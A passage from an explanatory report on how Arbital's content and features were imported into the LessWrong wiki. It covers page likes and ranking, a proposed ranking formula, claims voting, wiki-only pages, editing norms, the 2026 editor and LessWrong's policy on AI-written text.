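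One commenter on Borhanian's scrape put the value of Arbital's features at no more than about 30% and thought the text mattered far more. A commenter on the postmortem took the opposite view, arguing that much of Arbital's value was in the software, just as MediaWiki would still be important if Wikipedia disappeared. They wanted a private copy of Arbital for writing about charities, and offered to help with documentation if the company released the code. Andreev was still impressed by the software and thought he would struggle to find a better site for writing explanations. But he had come to agree with Greg Schwartz, a designer who had urged him in 2015 to drop features. Andreev thought the project had too many moving parts, many of which people did not really use.

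These views partly concern different things, since the 30% figure is about what the features added for people reading the existing pages, while the commenter who wanted a private copy was thinking of pages nobody had written yet. The warm response to the alignment articles in 2025 favours the text over the features, because readers enjoyed the articles in one fixed order with no tailoring. But most of those articles explain a single idea and make sense on their own, whereas the mathematics lessons relied more on their sequence. The team could have measured what the sequence added by giving some readers the tailored routes and others the same explanations in one fixed order, but Andreev's account mentions no such comparison.

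## Likes, claims and editing: who judges and changes a page

The likes that rank a page's lenses also determine where the page appears in LessWrong's index. Before 2025, readers could vote only on individual edits to a wiki page. Those votes added to the editor's karma, and the team hoped they would encourage good work. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, this "didn't quite work out", and even if it had, readers would still have had no way to judge a whole page. Nathan Young had already asked, in *Improving the LessWrong Wiki* (2022), for every wiki page to have karma "to signal what people think of it".

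### How likes rank pages

Readers can like a page by clicking the thumbs-up button in its top right corner, or like a single lens by clicking the same icon on its tab. Other readers can see who liked each page or lens. A like has the same weight as the reader's strong vote, the heavier of the two kinds of vote on LessWrong posts and comments. Strong votes carry more weight for users with more karma, so a page with a score of 40 may have far fewer than 40 supporters.

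Arbital's likes raised a page in search results and gave its authors karma. LessWrong kept the effect on visibility but dropped the karma, which removes one reason to like a page dishonestly. In *Arbital likes* (2016), Andreev and Eric B warned readers against liking pages just to give their friends more karma, and the imported copy still has that warning. But someone who explains a concept in a wiki page now gets no karma from its likes, while the same explanation published as a post could earn plenty. Qiaochu Yuan had complained that Arbital gave writers little credit, and the new likes do little to change that.

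The Concepts page ranks pages from highest to lowest by the score of their best-liked version. In the announcement's example, page A's main text has a score of 30 and one of its lenses has 50, so page A ranks above page B, which has 40. If the scores were added together, page A would have 80, and a reader could push a page up the list by liking every tab. Instead, an extra lens raises a page's score only if it becomes more popular than every other version.

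A commenter called plex objected that the Concepts page mixed articles with tags, and that heavily used tags ranked low if nobody had written a good article for them. The tag "Rationality Quotes" was on 136 posts but had a score of zero, so readers had to click many times to reach it. This is a problem for people who use the page to see what kinds of posts LessWrong has. Plex suggested ranking pages by something like (*k* + 10)(*t* + 10), where *k* is the page's score from likes and *t* is the number of posts with the tag. Adding 10 to each number keeps the product from being zero when either number is zero. The table compares Rationality Quotes with two invented pages.

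| Page | Score from likes (*k*) | Tagged posts (*t*) | (*k* + 10)(*t* + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality Quotes | 0 | 136 | 10 × 146 = 1,460 |
| Invented article that is also a tag | 60 | 5 | 70 × 15 = 1,050 |
| Invented wiki-only page | 60 | 0 | 70 × 10 = 700 |

Both invented pages rank above Rationality Quotes by likes alone, but below it by plex's formula. To overtake it, the article with five tagged posts would need a score of 88, and the wiki-only page would need 137. Likes would also count for much more on popular tags. Each extra point would add 146 to the total for Rationality Quotes but only 10 for the wiki-only page. The formula would therefore push down most of the imported Arbital pages, which the team thought made more sense as wiki pages than as tags. Plex acknowledged other drawbacks, including that readers would find the order hard to understand.

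A team member replied that likes already let people take tagged posts into account. Anyone who thought a page deserved attention, whether for its article, its posts or the importance of its concept, could like it and move it up. The team member did not particularly want to promote Rationality Quotes, but said plex was free to like it. They generally thought a page should not rank highly just because it had many tagged posts.

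In the same reply, the team member said that much of the existing score came from their own likes and Ben Pace's, as the two had gone through the pages and liked the ones they wanted to promote. The early order therefore reflected the preferences of two staff members more than those of LessWrong's readers. Other users' likes can change the order, but pages near the bottom get fewer visitors and so fewer chances to be liked.

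The reply also allowed more reasons for liking a page than Arbital did. In his guide to Arbital's features, Andreev told readers to like a page only if it did its job well, so a two-sentence page about *The Matrix* did not deserve a like, even from someone who loved the film. On LessWrong, a high score can mean that a page is well written or that its subject is important, and readers cannot tell which. Plex's complaint was about finding posts, and a separate list sorted by the number of tagged posts would address it without changing how articles rank.

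Plex also noticed that many pages had no category and that ordinary users could not assign one. The team member confirmed that only administrators could and said this perhaps needed more thought.

### Claims

Arbital let readers vote on whether they agreed with a page separately from liking it. A reader could therefore like a long post arguing that humans do not cause global warming, for its evidence and testable hypothesis, but vote against its conclusion. According to Andreev's guide, readers gave a probability to a factual proposition, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer". For a recommendation, such as that countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin, they marked how much they approved. They could see how others had voted and hover over a cluster of votes to see the voters' names.

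These votes became central to Arbital in 2016, when the team turned to discussion and built its new design around claims, the propositions that readers voted on. According to the *Arbital postmortem*, each claim would have its own page, so everyone could see where people mostly agreed and where they did not. One of Andreev's favourite results from this period was a page of predictions from the blog Slate Star Codex.

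For this to work, voters had to understand a claim in the same way, and often they did not. One user, Ted Sanders, found it hard to form an opinion on a claim that contained the word "many", which could have meant 5, 50 or 500. If someone else agreed with the claim, Sanders learned nothing from that unless he knew which number they had in mind. He thought Arbital urgently needed community standards for claims, because otherwise people would only be signalling their opinions at each other.

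One claim on Arbital was that claims are significantly more useful when they are "fairly well-specified and unambiguous". Its author tried to make this claim precise too, defining "significantly" as at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models of the world. Someone replied that the figure did not make much sense to them, and that ambiguous claims could sometimes help to get a quick sense of people's views. The author admitted that the claim was partly a test, and that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected.

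LessWrong used to have a feature similar to Arbital's claims, built with the research organisation Ought. Writers could embed a yes-or-no question in a post or comment, and readers could hover over it to see other people's probabilities or click to add their own. When Ought closed the service behind it, the LessWrong team imported the existing questions and predictions, but nobody could add new ones. The team considered the two features nearly identical, so in 2025 it restored the old one under Arbital's name.

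The announcement gave no standards for wording claims, so the problem Sanders described remains. That problem is less serious for a prediction about a specific event, because the writer can say in advance what would count as a yes.

### Wiki-only pages and redlinks

The relaunch let ordinary users create wiki-only pages for the first time. A checkbox determines whether readers can also use a page as a tag. Ruby's *What's a Wikitag?* (2025) gives several reasons to turn tagging off. An idea may be too specific to apply to whole posts, such as one way of drawing the probabilities of two events as a square. A page may duplicate an existing tag, as Arbital's page on the probability form of Bayes' rule does. It may be more like a publicly owned post than a label for a concept, or it may be someone's personal wiki page.

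Once a page is wiki-only, it no longer shows a list of posts, and LessWrong stops suggesting it to people who are tagging. If posts were already tagged with it, the tag disappears from them. Editors can easily reverse the setting, so Ruby thought getting it right was not very important.

A redlink is a link to a wiki page that doesn't exist yet. On Arbital, redlinks usually marked concepts that still needed an explanation, and the LessWrong team invited users to write the missing pages.

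Readers can also attach reactions to particular passages of a wiki page. This falls short of the Google Docs-style comments Young had asked for in 2022. Arbital had offered something close to those, since readers could select text in a paragraph and comment on it. The history page now lists changes to the main text, lenses, summaries and settings, along with comments on the page and its use as a tag.

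### Editing a page

Users can now open a wiki page for editing by triple-clicking on it, a feature one reader welcomed. The team encouraged edits, especially to short or unfinished pages, but set a "substantially higher bar" for changes to high-quality imported pages, particularly those written in a single author's voice.

This standard is reasonable because many of the alignment pages are effectively essays by Yudkowsky, and a few unmarked changes would leave readers unable to tell which opinions were his. But the pages date from 2017 or earlier, and some of their vocabulary is out of use. Someone who wants to update a page can write a lens, but that would be excessive for a small correction.

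The announcement did not specify what would meet the higher standard or who would decide. This uncertainty could discourage the people the wiki needs. Before the relaunch, in a discussion of what would make LessWrong users edit the wiki more, one user said the main obstacle was social rather than technical. A developer had disliked a page this user created, and after some back and forth the user felt unwelcome. They expected further contributions to lead to long debates or be removed too. Lenses reduce this risk, but they do not show editors in advance which changes the team will accept.

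Several readers of the 2025 announcement asked for better tools. Plex wanted an easy-to-find feed of recent changes, perhaps on the front page for people who had edited the wiki. Plex argued that any community of editors would center on such a feed, because they would notice and encourage each other's work there. The team had built an activity feed for the wiki years earlier, but had put it on a dashboard that a new editor might never visit.

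Another reader wanted a list of the articles a user had worked on. Profiles listed every edit separately, so repeated edits to one article could fill a user's edit list. Someone replied that the requested list didn't exist yet but was an obvious thing to want. In the 2024 *Multiuser wiki* exchange, Habryka had considered having people's profiles list the wiki pages they created, but doubted that this would bring the pages much attention. The reader's request was also about credit, since a list of articles shows what someone has contributed better than a long list of small edits.

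A third reader wanted to dispute part of an argument about instrumental goals, which are goals pursued as a means to something else. Clicking the comment button hid the article and opened a space for questions and proposed changes to the wikitag. The person who replied agreed that the wording overemphasized proposing changes, but defended making comments less prominent on wiki pages than on posts, because more comments on wiki pages would become outdated as the pages changed. This is reasonable for complaints about wording, which an edit can resolve, but an objection to a single-author essay may stay relevant for as long as the essay does.

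### The 2025 design and the 2026 editor

The team redesigned the look of wiki pages a few weeks before the import so that it could find bugs and see how many people complained. The new design resembles that of LessWrong's posts, except that the table of contents is always visible rather than appearing only when the reader hovers over it.

The new editor of early 2026 was a separate project. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that the team had switched its text editor to Lexical, a framework for building such editors. The new version automatically saved posts to LessWrong's servers as people typed, and added a menu for inserting special elements and a way for AI systems to edit or comment on a draft.

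Posts got the new automatic saving, but wiki pages kept the old system, which stores a backup on the writer's own device. Someone who spends days writing a long lens therefore has less protection than someone writing a post, and can't count on finding the unsaved text on another computer.

The announcement also changed the rules on text written by large language models. Writers have to put such text in a marked block that names the model. This applies to text a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and to text a person wrote but a model substantially revised. Light editing by a model is exempt, as are facts and arguments that a writer found with a model's help but put into their own words. LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector of AI-written text.

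The rules are about posts, and the announcement did not explain how they apply to the wiki. The main reason for them is that readers treat a text as testimony about what its author believes, and a model's text cannot be such testimony. That reason fits a lens in one person's voice much better than a page that ten people have edited, which does not represent any one person's beliefs. Another reason, given by one moderator, is that writers implicitly vouch for each statement as interesting and worth a reader's time. This applies equally well to a page with many editors.

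One commenter cared less about who had written the text than about whether anyone had checked the facts, and suggested marking unverified claims that came from a model. On a reference page, where people look things up, this is probably more useful than a warning about who wrote the text. But the 2026 rules don't require any disclosure from an editor who repeats a model's mistake in their own words.

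### Signs of activity since the relaunch

There is little public evidence of how much people have used the wiki since February 2025. In its fundraising post for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, named the site's three biggest coding projects of 2025 as an overhaul of the underlying code, better tools for moderators, and a new feed on the front page. The overhaul took about eight months of staff time. The post does not mention the wiki or Arbital among the year's achievements or in the plans for 2026, which included new tools based on language models.

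The omission does not show that the wiki was inactive. Fundraising posts emphasise what might persuade donors, this one referred to a long list of smaller improvements without describing them, and much of the work on the import may have taken place in 2024. But if the wiki had attracted a busy community of editors, Lightcone would have had a good reason to tell donors.

The post's traffic figures did not separate wiki pages from the rest of LessWrong. The site had about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025. That was almost twice as many users as in earlier years, although Lightcone thought that visits by AI agents had roughly doubled the apparent growth. The post's measures of writing were about posts, of which LessWrong had 748 that November. The wiki's edit histories are public, so someone could count the new pages, lenses and editors since the import, but nobody seems to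 have published such a count.
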